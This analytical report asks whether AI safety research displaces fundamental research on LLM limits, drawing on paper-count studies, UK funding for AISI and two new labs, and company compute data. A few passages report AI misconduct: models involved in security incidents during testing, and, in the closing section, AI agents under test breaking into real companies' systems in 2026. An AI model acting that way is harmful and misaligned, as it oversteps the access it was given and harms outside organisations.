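Research on generalisation therefore declined only relative to research on other limitations. Its share of LLM research grew between 2022 and 2025, and its share of AI research grew much more. The early figures are based on few papers and could be far off, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of about twenty for the number of generalisation papers to have fallen. Reasoning kept its share of limitation papers, so the number of papers on reasoning grew roughly as fast as the number on limitations overall.

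This rules out the simplest version of the complaint, that researchers write fewer papers on these subjects than they used to, but they might have written more if less work had gone into safety mitigation.

### Safety papers at ten conferences

Silva counted 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, in the study of 69,290 conference papers that found safety had overtaken ethics. Growth was fastest after 2023, with the count rising from 160 that year to 580 in 2024. Silva defined safety narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of human control.

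An LLM first classified each paper as safety, ethics, reliability, or general machine learning. A second model then checked the safety and ethics papers more closely and removed those in which safety or ethics was only a side issue. This reduced the six-year total of safety papers from 3,172 to 2,182.

The second step is the least reliable part of the count. Silva repeated it on a sample with a different LLM, and the two models agreed on 85% of papers. However, most papers passed, so the models would often have agreed by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

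κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The reported kappa was 0.46, which indicates only moderate agreement. It implies chance agreement of about 72%, since (0.85 − 0.72)/(1 − 0.72) ≈ 0.46. Another agreement statistic, less affected by lopsided results, was 0.79. One of the researchers also reviewed 34 papers on which the models disagreed and sided with the study's own model on 29.

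This uncertainty affects how fast safety's share appears to have grown more than whether it grew. Before the second step, the share was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher in every year. With those points added back, it rises fourfold, from roughly 2% to 8%, rather than thirteenfold, from 0.5% to 6.4%. Growth is rapid in both versions, but the thirteenfold figure depends on a very small starting share that a few decisions could change.

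Three subjects made up 72% of the confirmed safety papers: interpretability (761 papers), red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses (422), and alignment training (398). Only 37 papers, or 1.7%, were on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems reason and act. The mix of subjects changed greatly as the field grew. The paper counts in this table are calculated from the published percentages.

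| Group of safety papers | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 19 (55.9%) | about 417 (32.5%) |
| Attacks, defences, behaviour training and risk evaluation | about 6 (18%) | about 770 (60%) |
| Agent foundations | 6 (17.6%) | about 8 (0.6%) |

The number of papers on agent foundations, the most theoretical branch of AI safety, barely changed while the rest of the field multiplied. Silva writes that agent foundations almost disappeared, which is true only of its share of safety papers. This pattern is consistent with a preference for practical work, but it is weak evidence about research on the limits of LLMs, because agent foundations mostly concerns idealised agents and six papers are too few to establish a trend.

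Whether interpretability counts as fundamental research matters more. If it does, the number of fundamental papers from interpretability alone rose from 19 to about 417, or from 0.3% to 2.1% of all accepted conference papers. The rest of safety would then account for 4.3% in 2025. On this view, safety research has produced a great deal of fundamental research. Biderman and colleagues would disagree, because they think most interpretability research is not yet fundamental enough. Paper counts cannot settle this disagreement, since someone would have to read the interpretability papers and judge what each one explains.

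The growth of safety research also did not noticeably shrink ethics, the field closest to it. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 and stayed between 5% and 7% of the total, although their share fell to 4.2% at the machine learning and language conferences, where 97% of the safety papers appeared. This is some evidence that a field can keep growing alongside safety, but ethics has its own conferences, and research on the limits of LLMs may be more easily crowded out.

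### Why estimates of safety's size differ

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) got a figure almost twice the narrow count for 2025. They searched titles and abstracts from the main machine learning and language conferences for words associated with harm. More than 2,000 papers matched in 2025, about 12% of the total, compared with about 600, or 9%, in 2022. Their keywords covered fairness and factual accuracy as well as attacks and dangerous uses. They chose specific phrases to avoid false matches but had too many papers to check by hand. They warn that the trends are more reliable than the exact numbers.

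The growth of safety research looks much less dramatic in this broader count. Over three years, safety papers more than tripled, growing faster than AI research as a whole, but papers on generative AI (systems such as LLMs that produce text or images) grew tenfold, from about 900 to 9,000.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They began with 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. Some were very general, such as "testing" and "validation" on the safety list. In a trial on papers with known subjects, the safety keywords found 91% of the safety papers but also produced many false matches, so an LLM checked the 11,831 papers that matched and kept 6,442. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched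 both.

Their data are less useful for recent trends because they lack the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest conferences. Those conferences published 43% of the 2025 papers in Silva's data.

An older estimate, still in circulation, is that safety made up only 2% of AI research. It comes from researchers at Georgetown University, as reported in Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024). The share was 5% for American papers published from 2017 to 2021 and 1% for Chinese ones. The Georgetown team used a broad definition of safety, but it compared safety with AI research of every kind, and most of its data came from before ChatGPT. The estimate is useful for showing how small the field was, but it is weak evidence of safety's share of research on today's LLMs.

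| Count | Papers searched | What counts as safety | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgetown, reported by Semafor | AI research worldwide, mostly before ChatGPT | Broad, including bias | 2% |
| Roytburg and Miller | 102,329 papers, 2020–2025 | Includes robustness and explanations of narrow systems | 2.8%; 6.3% with ethics |
| Silva | 69,290 papers, 2020–2025 | Risks from highly capable systems | 3.1%; 9.2% with ethics |
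| Silva | 20,160 papers, 2025 only | The same | 6.4%; 12.4% with ethics |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard | About 18,000 papers, 2025 only | Words for many harms, including unfairness and factual errors | about 12% |

The two highest figures for 2025 nearly match if the narrower count includes ethics as well as safety. The match may be partly coincidental, because the studies classify some subjects differently. Chalkidis and Søgaard, whose keywords include "factual" and "truthful", would usually count a paper on why LLMs state falsehoods as safety research. Silva classifies truthfulness under reliability, which is separate from safety.

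Counts with similar totals can also disagree widely about which papers are safety papers. Over the six years, safety alone made up 2.8% and 3.1% of the papers in the two largest conference counts. Silva traced 1,882 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety and found only 27% were safety papers under the narrower definition. Another 31% fell under reliability and 32% under general machine learning, with most of the rest under ethics.

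Reliability papers are the hardest to classify when testing for crowding out. Roytburg and Miller's safety keywords include "out-of-distribution" and "distributional shift", which refer to data that differs from a model's training data. Kostikova and colleagues would classify much of that work as research on generalisation. A boom in such papers could therefore appear as growth in safety research in the first count and as growth in research on limits in the second. Anyone testing for displacement has to assign these papers to one category before looking at the trend.

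### How many papers could safety have displaced?

Silva's yearly figures give a rough upper limit on how much research safety work could have displaced at these conferences. The last column shows safety's share of the papers added since the previous row.

| Year | All papers | Safety | Everything else | Safety's part of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 6,912 | – |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 10,576 | 3% |
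| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 13,933 | 11% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 18,878 | 12% |

Between 2020 and 2025, the number of papers outside safety at the conferences grew by a factor of 2.7, from 6,912 to 18,878. Safety papers accounted for 1,248 of the total increase of 13,214 papers, about 9%.

Suppose each of those 1,248 papers displaced a paper on another subject. Without the growth in safety papers, the conferences would have accepted 20,126 papers on other subjects in 2025 instead of 18,878, so those subjects would have lost 6.2% of their potential total. If the loss had been spread evenly, a subject that would have had 1,000 papers would have lost 62, far fewer than it might gain or lose through ordinary changes in fashion.

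However, the loss could be uneven across subjects. If a third of the added safety papers had replaced papers on LLM limits, that subject would have lost 416 papers, which could be a large share of its work. The conference totals would look the same. The claim is therefore plausible only if safety draws heavily on people who would otherwise study limits, or if each safety paper takes more work than the paper it replaces. Both are possible, but the size of safety research alone does not make either likely.

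One-for-one replacement is a pessimistic assumption, because the ten conferences nearly tripled the number of papers they accepted. Displacement is more likely when a conference accepted fewer papers than the year before. AAAI, for example, went from 1,694 papers in 2021 to 1,369 in 2022, and the main ACL conference went from 1,072 in 2023 to 937 in 2024.

### Effort, quality and unpublished work

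The number of papers is a poor measure of effort. Suppose a red-teaming paper takes one person six months and a paper on a new architecture takes two years. The 1,248 added safety papers would then represent only as much work as 312 architecture papers. If safety papers took more work than the others, counting papers would understate the effort spent on safety. Some evidence suggests that many safety papers need fairly few resources, since 94% of those in Silva's count relied on automated measurements and only about 1% involved studies of people. But automated tests of a large model can use a great deal of computing power, which a count of papers does not record.

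Ease of publishing could also change what researchers choose to study. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that academics prefer to study harms they can find with red-teaming and existing labelled data, because progress is likely and careers depend on publications. They acknowledge that this explanation rests heavily on their own impressions. If they are right, pressure to publish would lead researchers to choose mitigation over slow work on limits, even without extra money for safety.

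The totals also don't reflect quality. A proof that no transformer can solve a certain class of problems and a small improvement to a toxicity filter each count as one paper. If the number of papers on generalisation rose from 20 to 400, the additional papers could contain many new explanations or hardly any. Counting citations would help a little, but papers on fashionable subjects attract more of them, and they take years to accumulate.

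Counts of conference papers miss much of the research companies do. Semafor noted that OpenAI was not a major contributor to the research in the Georgetown data, and that large technology companies had begun to publish less as AI became more commercially valuable. A company could double its team working on alternatives to the transformer, or move that team to safety, without any change in the paper counts.

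Safety research appears outside conferences too. Silva found only 28 papers on biological risks, tests for dangerous capabilities, deception by models and methods for controlling models, although these subjects are prominent in companies' safety policies. The study left out preprints, workshops, journals and industry reports, where more of this work may appear. Theoretical work on LLM limits may also appear in mathematics or computer science journals that none of the conference counts covered.

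The figures also depend on how researchers describe their work, because all four of the recent counts used titles and abstracts. Someone who presented a study of model errors as a robustness paper in 2020 might present the same study as a safety paper in 2025. Safety research would then appear to grow and robustness research to shrink, even though the work itself had not changed. Checking the full text of a sample of papers from each year would show how much of the growth comes from new labels.

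### Papers on new architectures

None of these counts has a separate category for new architectures. Silva's scheme would place most such papers in general machine learning, with work on efficiency, learning theory and scientific applications. That class makes up most of the 18,878 papers outside safety in 2025, so architecture research could have shrunk while the class grew. Kostikova and colleagues would include a paper on a new memory design only if its abstract discussed a limitation of LLMs in enough detail. They might then file it under long documents or computing costs, with papers that make small changes to a standard transformer.

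A better count would record whether each paper changes the model's basic computation and, separately, whether it tries to explain or remove a failure that greater scale would not fix. A faster transformer might meet only the first criterion and a proof about transformers only the second, while a recurrent hybrid designed to track state would meet both. Researchers could apply these criteria to existing collections of papers, provided they first checked the classifier against human readers and reported interpretability separately. They would also need to start the count in 2020 or earlier, because one that began after ChatGPT would miss architecture research from before the rush to build LLMs.

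## How do governments, foundations and investors divide their money?

Budgets show what funders chose to support and when, whereas papers show what researchers finished, sometimes years after a funder agreed to pay for it. Budgets can therefore reveal whether money for one kind of research fell as money for the other rose. But they record only what funders intended the money for, and the research may turn out differently.

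In the United Kingdom, one ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), pays for both kinds of research. It runs the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models and studies how to make them safer. It also provides the core budget of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research. In 2026, UKRI backed two new laboratories to look for alternatives to current AI.

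### Two laboratories for new kinds of AI

In March 2026 the UK government invited universities to bid for a Fundamental AI Research Lab, worth up to £40 million over six years. The lab would rethink how developers build AI instead of training existing systems on more data. *Government to create new lab to keep UK in the fast lane* gives hallucinations, unreliable memory and unpredictable reasoning as examples of problems the lab might tackle.

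The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the part of UKRI that ran the competition, went further in its terms. EPSRC's *Fundamental AI Research Lab (Grant)* states that AI needs advances that overcome the "structural limitations of current systems", and that larger models alone will not provide them. Applicants could choose any subject that commercial laboratories were not already pursuing. The competition is therefore among the public programmes closest to funding what this report calls fundamental research.

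In June UKRI announced two laboratories instead of one and raised the total to £60 million. University College London leads the Science of Fundamental AI Research (SOFAIR) Lab, which will explore new architectures. The University of Oxford leads the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery (BOLD) Lab, which will study new ways for AI to learn. If they share the money equally, each will receive at most £30 million, a quarter less than the single laboratory would have received.

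Most of that money is conditional. Each laboratory receives about £8 million at first, so in June the government had committed only about £16 million of the £60 million. The initial sum reflects the terms of the original call, which offered each laboratory up to £6 million for 18 months of research and £1.9 million to train at least ten doctoral students over six years. UKRI said it would release the rest after an assessment in autumn 2026. Under EPSRC's timetable, each laboratory submits a full proposal about six months after it starts, and an expert panel reviews the proposal. EPSRC aims to confirm the outcome by the start of February 2027, so the laboratories may have to recruit people before they know whether the longer programme will go ahead.

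Even the money already committed will not all produce additional research. EPSRC's initial grant covers 80% of the research cost, so a university must find £1.5 million of a £7.5 million project. If it takes this from a fund that supports other theorists, some of the new research will replace existing research. The competition also favoured established groups, because universities had only 12 days from the announcement to register their interest and applicants needed a strong record in fundamental AI research. Much of the money will therefore probably pay people who already work in the field. The clearest addition is the 20 or more doctoral students.

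The June announcement also gave more attention to cost and national independence than the March one. UKRI wants SOFAIR to produce open-source AI that runs on widely available hardware, and BOLD to find ways for AI to learn without vast data centres. David Barber, who leads SOFAIR, still cited AI's inaccurate answers as a reason to look beyond the few architectures used today. However, a more efficient transformer would run on cheaper hardware but still have all the transformer's limits.

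Both laboratories are also expected to help create companies. The University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI research lab* (2026) describes BOLD's plan to multiply the public money through partnerships with industry. DSIT estimates that each pound of public research funding attracts £2 of private investment on average. At that rate, the two laboratories would attract another £120 million. But companies may prefer to fund robots or cheaper models rather than proofs about what LLMs can't do, so research on limits at these laboratories may have to compete more with commercial aims than with safety.

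### Money for safety

DSIT (2025) planned to give AISI, the safety institute, £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the following four years. The two laboratories, SOFAIR and BOLD, would together get £10 million a year if they received the full £60 million over six years, about a sixth of AISI's annual budget.

This comparison understates fundamental research, because British universities also do it with other grants. UKRI launched an AI strategy in February 2026, and the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* reports £1.6 billion in funding directly targeted at AI over four years. That is £400 million a year, or 40 times the planned spending on the two laboratories. *£60m investment backs next generation of UK AI research*, from SES, a group of English universities, lists "technology development and future foundations" and responsible and trustworthy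 AI among the strategy's six priorities. UKRI could therefore be spending far more on both kinds of research than the budgets of AISI and the new laboratories show.

The AI Security Institute also reports more than £15 million in grants for research into solutions. These grants may draw more theorists away from studying LLM limits than the institute's tests do, because university researchers could apply for them. But some of the grants could pay for fundamental research.

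The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), another public body, funds an AI safety programme called Safeguarded AI and research in many other fields. DSIT plans to increase ARIA's budget from £184 million in 2025/26 to £400 million in 2029/30. The plan gives only the agency's total, so it doesn't show how much will go to AI safety.

AISI's allocation fell by £6 million a year, probably not because of the new laboratories. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported the institute's £240 million settlement in June 2025, nine months before the government invited bids for the first laboratory. DSIT described the £60 million a year as enough to maintain AISI's current operations. Ministers did not change AISI's allocation when they later increased the laboratories' funding from £40 million to £60 million.

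Four months later, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute, equal to half its four-year settlement. The announcement did not specify when the money would be spent. If AISI spends it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget will rise to £100 million a year, ten times the yearly cost of the two laboratories.

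The timing suggests that ministers were responding to recent dangers. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in security incidents during testing. Two days before the Treasury's announcement, governments and companies around the world had shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. If ministers had not given AISI the £120 million, they would probably have spent it on some other form of security or saved it. They would have been much less likely to give it to people studying new architectures.

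The £120 million was part of a larger package. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), from a trade association that had asked for more AISI funding, puts the whole package at more than £700 million, including over £415 million for AI security. Most of this security money isn't for mitigation in the sense of reducing the harms of existing models:

- £165 million is for biosecurity, including a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and for medical countermeasures.
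- £130 million is for cyber defence, including AI tools that look for weaknesses in other computer systems.
- £120 million is for AISI, and most of this probably is mitigation.

Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. This spending is closer to mitigation because it deals with harm from systems already in use.

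HM Treasury's list of measures did not include SOFAIR or BOLD. This is weak evidence of neglect, because the government had announced their funding in June and had not yet completed the assessment that would release most of it. Still, the new money went mainly to security, British companies and the use of AI in public services.

Some of the package could not have supported fundamental research. OpenAI and Anthropic offered the biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for their models, more than three times the full budget of SOFAIR and BOLD. Scientists can use these credits to run existing LLMs, but universities can't use them to pay theorists' salaries. Including the credits in the safety total would exaggerate how much money ministers could have spent differently.

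### Private investment in alternatives

Private investors have put far more money into new AI companies. According to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall*, by November 2025 investors had put more than $1 billion into Safe Superintelligence, founded by the former OpenAI executive Ilya Sutskever. That is more than ten times the maximum that the two British laboratories can receive. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was leaving to start a company to work on models with real-world reasoning, after clashing with Meta's leadership over the direction of research.

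Many of these founders chose subjects they thought large companies had neglected. Some chose safety, and others chose AI that understands the real world. This doesn't fit easily with the idea that safety is favoured and alternatives to LLMs are neglected. People who care about either can be at odds with a company that wants to improve its current products.

It is hard to tell how much of this investment pays for fundamental research, because start-ups also have to buy computing power and build products, and may keep their research secret. Safe Superintelligence's name suggests an interest in safety, but the company could pursue safety through a new architecture, better training of existing models, or both. Its $1 billion therefore can't be counted wholly as funding for either mitigation or fundamental research.

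Even the $1 billion that Safe Superintelligence reportedly raised is small compared with spending on computing power. Axios reported that training a single model of the size leading companies build could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and might soon cost nearly $1 billion. Nvidia, which makes most of its money from AI chips, sold more than $50 billion of data-centre chips in its latest quarter, so Safe Superintelligence's funding was equal to about 2% of those sales. These figures give an idea of what a new company must pay to compete, but they don't compare spending on LLMs with spending on their alternatives, because companies use the chips for products and for all kinds of research.

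The British laboratories will also have limited computing power. The UK government's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper, more reliable* promises them access worth tens of millions of pounds. For the original single laboratory, EPSRC guaranteed 2 million hours a year on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train most AI models. This equals about 230 chips running all year. Researchers could use them to test many ideas on small models. But a new architecture that beats the transformer on a small model might lose that advantage on a larger one, and testing this could cost more than the laboratory's budget.

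Diverting money from safety would not close this gap, because AISI's planned £60 million a year would not pay for one training run at the prices Axios reported. Jakob Foerster, who leads BOLD, accepts that Britain can't outspend the largest companies and hopes to find methods that need less data and computing power. If such methods can be found, losing even a few million pounds to safety could seriously set back the research.

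### Is it the same money?

The table gives the main sums, with yearly averages where the source states a period. Amounts for different periods should not be added together.

| Programme or company | Amount | Period | Yearly average | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOFAIR and BOLD | Up to £60m | Six years | £10m | Mainly fundamental | UK government |
| AISI, planned budget | £240m | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60m | Mainly mitigation | DSIT |
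| AISI, October 2026 increase | £120m | Not stated | £40m if over three years | Mainly mitigation | HM Treasury |
| AISI, grants | Over £15m | Not stated | – | Mitigation, possibly both | AI Security Institute |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | Not stated | – | Mitigation | Professional Security |
| UKRI, funding targeted at AI | £1.6bn | 2026 to 2030 | £400m | Both, and other AI work | UK government |
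| ARIA, all fields | £1.22bn | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £305m | Both, and other sciences | DSIT |
| Safe Superintelligence | Over $1bn | Raised by November 2025 | – | Unclear | Axios |
| Nvidia's data-centre chip sales | Over $50bn | One quarter of 2025 | – | Computing power for all uses | Axios |

The new laboratories could also contribute to safety. Mirella Lapata, quoted by the University of Edinburgh School of Informatics, expects SOFAIR to study the architectures and learning principles needed for more reliable and transparent systems. Foerster wants BOLD's systems to be better aligned with human needs. Moving government money from AISI to SOFAIR might therefore reduce safety research less than the table implies.

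AISI and UKRI have separate lines in DSIT's budget, so more money for one does not automatically mean less for the other. But DSIT can move money when a programme underspends or disappoints. In its plan, the department says it will "deprioritise investment that is not delivering" and spend more on what works, and it describes the published figures as a guide. DSIT could therefore shift money between safety and fundamental research without a new settlement from the Treasury.

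How much the laboratories lose because AISI exists depends on where its money would otherwise go. They could lose at most £60 million a year, which is AISI's whole planned budget. If the government gave all of it to fundamental AI research instead, the laboratories' yearly budget could rise from £10 million to £70 million.

The loss would be tiny if DSIT instead spread the money across the rest of its research in proportion to existing plans. UKRI accounts for about 66% of the department's £58.5 billion research budget for the four years, and the £1.6 billion targeted at AI is about 4.1% of UKRI's share. Of AISI's £240 million, AI research at UKRI would then receive

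£240 million × 0.66 × 0.041 ≈ £6.5 million.

This is about £1.6 million a year, and fundamental research would be only one of six priorities competing for it. Neither extreme is a realistic forecast, but together they show that we can learn very little about what fundamental research has lost from the size of AISI's budget alone.

Civil Service World reports that AISI's £240 million came from £2 billion that the government had set aside for its AI Opportunities Action Plan. The £2 billion was also meant to fund a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource (a network of public computers) and provide up to £500 million for a unit to support British AI companies. Without AISI, some of its money might have gone to these other parts of the plan.

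This matters to the new laboratories because their computing time comes from the AI Research Resource. Safety spending might therefore affect their access to chips more than it affects their grants. EPSRC also warns that the government can give other users priority, for example during a national crisis, and reschedule a laboratory's work. If urgent security research took the chips that SOFAIR had booked, an experiment on a new architecture would have to wait. The network's booking records would show whether this had happened and how long the delay lasted.

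Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research. If it gave less to safety, the money might go to its other causes rather than to research on the limits of LLMs.

British budgets are also a poor guide to other countries. In the United States, for example, the National Science Foundation funds university research, while a separate body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models with companies, so officials may never have to choose between the two kinds of research within one ministry's budget.

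In Britain, funding for SOFAIR and BOLD rose in June 2026 and funding for AISI rose in October. We would expect this if the laboratories and AISI had separate budgets, or if concern about AI had increased the money available for both. But the laboratories might still have received more than £60 million if AISI had cost less.

EPSRC's assessment of the laboratories will be a better test, because about £44 million depends on it. If the expert panel approved the laboratories' plans but the government gave them less than promised and moved the difference to security, that would be direct evidence of displacement. A cut made because the panel found the plans weak would not be evidence of it. Outsiders would need to see both the panel's recommendation and the final award to tell these cases apart.

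## How do AI companies divide their staff and computing power?

The few companies that train the largest LLMs have far more staff and chips than any public laboratory. In each company, the same managers divide these resources between safety teams and other researchers, so safety work could displace other research more than it would under a government's separate budgets. But no major developer is known to publish an audited breakdown of its resources across safety, products and fundamental research.

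Anthropic, which makes Claude, has had to disclose a good deal because it plans to sell shares to the public, but its draft prospectus gave no figure for safety spending, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Anthropic did warn investors that safety research competes with model development for limited computing power, money and skilled researchers. This comes close to admitting that safety research crowds out model development, but most model development consists of improving LLMs, and very little of it may concern their fundamental limits. The warning could also mean that model development takes resources from safety.

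Anthropic made its IPO filing public on 26 October 2026. Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company treats its computing power as a single pool and doesn't disclose how it divides it between training, research and customers.

### One week at Anthropic

Anthropic's September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, gives the most direct figure. From 13 to 20 July, about 6% of the computing power that the company used for AI research and development went to safety. For research directed by AI agents, the share was 12%. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* calls the safety work "safety monitoring", but Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability and evaluations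 among the work that Anthropic counted.

The 6% therefore mixes mitigation with some research that might count as fundamental. The other 94% is mixed too. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic counted computing as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. A test of a new architecture that promised to be both more reliable and more powerful would probably have fallen outside the safety share.

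A single week may also be untypical, since safety's share of computing power would look smaller during a large training run and larger during a pause in training. The figure also doesn't measure how many people work on safety. Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a very large model, so much more than 6% of the research staff could be working on safety.

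The figure does help bound how much computing power safety work could have displaced. Suppose Anthropic had stopped all its safety work that week and divided the chips among its other research projects in proportion to what each already had. Each project's computing power would have grown by 6/94, or about 6.4%. A team working on new architectures with 2% of the chips would have had 2.13%.

The loss would be much larger if managers had been choosing specifically between safety and new architectures. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If 6% of that went to safety, it came to about $360 million in six months, several times the maximum six-year funding for SOFAIR and BOLD, the two new British laboratories. Even a tenth of that $360 million would have paid for a substantial research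 programme on alternatives to the transformer. But nobody outside the company knows whether its managers considered this choice.

Some campaigners want a far larger share for safety. One option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would require companies to devote, for example, at least 70% of their computing power to serving outside users and at least 25% to safety research that they conduct openly. By comparison, Anthropic's 6% of research computing was about 4% of its total, based on Tom's Hardware's estimates. Safety would almost certainly displace other research under this proposal. If the 70% and 25% apply to the same total, only 5% would remain for everything else, and work on new architectures would have to fit into that 5% or qualify as safety.

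### Which resources are scarce?

Estimates of company spending show what safety research and other research might have to compete for. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, broke down the 2025 spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The table gives each category as a share of the company's total expenses.

| Category | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
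|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for research and training | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Computing for users | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | Included with staff | 27% | 15% |
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

The Chinese figures come from documents the companies had to publish before selling shares. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied on press reports of the company's projections and called the result somewhat speculative. Anthropic's draft prospectus later gave computing costs of $7.33 billion for 2025, close to Epoch AI's $6.8 billion. But total operating expenses were $12.65 billion, so staff and other costs came to about $5.3 billion, nearly twice Epoch AI's estimate.

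These categories don't separate safety from other research, but they show that computing for research and training was the largest expense at all three companies. A researcher with a new idea therefore needs computing power as well as a salary.

Anthropic doesn't seem to be short of money. At the end of June 2026, it held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. But it can't turn this into chips straight away, because it buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. It can rent extra chips at short notice, but usually at a higher price. In the filing, Anthropic described itself as consistently short of computing power, with more customer demand than it could meet.

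In the short run, chips for a new safety project probably have to come from other work, though not necessarily from experiments on new architectures. Over two or three years, the company can order more chips, which should ease the conflict.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's total computing capacity grew about 17-fold, from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 1.74 million at the end of 2025. Research on alternatives to LLMs could have lost more than nine-tenths of its share of that capacity over those two years and still had as much computing power as before.

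OpenAI used roughly half of its 2025 computing power for research and training and the rest to serve users. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that in 2024 most of the research half went to experiments rather than final training runs, so exploratory work has a lot of computing power to draw on. A thousandth of the research half at the end of 2025 would be nearly 900 chips, about four times what EPSRC guaranteed the original British laboratory. It is unknown how much of the research half goes to ideas that might replace the transformer, and most of it may go to small improvements in existing models.

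### Counting staff and publications

Olson (2026) tried to compare staff numbers in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. She gave what she called a rough estimate that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on "a single transatlantic flight". She also wrote that investment in safety roles looks like a rounding error next to the money spent on making systems more powerful.

A large airliner holds about 300 people. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to Mowshowitz, so 300 people would be less than 6% of its staff even if they all worked there. If Olson is roughly right, safety teams are too small to have taken many researchers from the rest of the industry, though they could have taken a large share of the researchers in a small specialty.

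Any estimate of how many staff work on safety depends heavily on which jobs count. Counting security engineers or interpretability researchers could raise the total by a large fraction.

Another substitute is to count what companies publish. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 posts from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, and used an LLM to estimate, from the titles alone, the probability that each item was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then labelled each item as safety or not, and fitted a curve for each company to show how safety's share of its publications changed over time.

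Safety's share of research rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. Finke, who thinks that share should be very high, was most surprised by Anthropic and concluded that its reputation as the safety company came mainly from its work around 2023. But the companies' 90% confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did, so the differences between them could be due to chance.

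The samples were small. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, or about six a year, so reclassifying one post would change an average year's share by about 17 percentage points. The collections also differ. Google DeepMind's index lists research papers, including much scientific work unrelated to its LLMs, while the other two consist of blog posts that each company chose to feature. Commenters pointed out that Finke's study had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, and Finke agreed to add it in a later version.

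Selective publication is a more serious difficulty, because companies publish little of their work on improving LLMs. Suppose a company has 20 safety projects and 80 others, and publishes 15 of the first and 5 of the second. Safety makes up 75% of its publications but only 20% of its research. If the company then publishes 15 of the other projects instead of 5, perhaps to attract customers, safety's share of publications falls to 50% even though its staff are doing the same work. Finke suggested that something like this could explain Anthropic's decline.

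Even with complete data, the study couldn't have tested for crowding out, because it had no category for fundamental limits. Finke heard from acquaintances at Google DeepMind that safety researchers there found it harder to get resources or permission to publish. This is hearsay, but it suggests that safety research isn't always favoured.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI made the best-known promise to reserve computing power for safety. It announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. The team was to get 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, to be used over four years.

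Less than a year later, in May 2024, both leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products. Fortune reported the same month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

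If these accounts are right, safety researchers didn't get chips that they had supposedly already secured. It isn't clear from the accounts who got the chips instead, but Leike's complaint about products suggests that training and serving commercial models took priority. Research on new architectures may well have been short of chips for the same reason.

The promise also applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not to what it would buy later. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for the end of that year, 20% would have been roughly 20,600 chips, or only 1.2% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise in full, it would soon have had little effect on the company's other research.

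### The summer of 2026

Events in 2026 are closer to a natural experiment. That summer, AI agents under test broke into real companies' systems, and developers suddenly had to put more effort into safety and security. If mitigation usually takes resources from fundamental research, exploratory teams should have lost people or chips over the following months.

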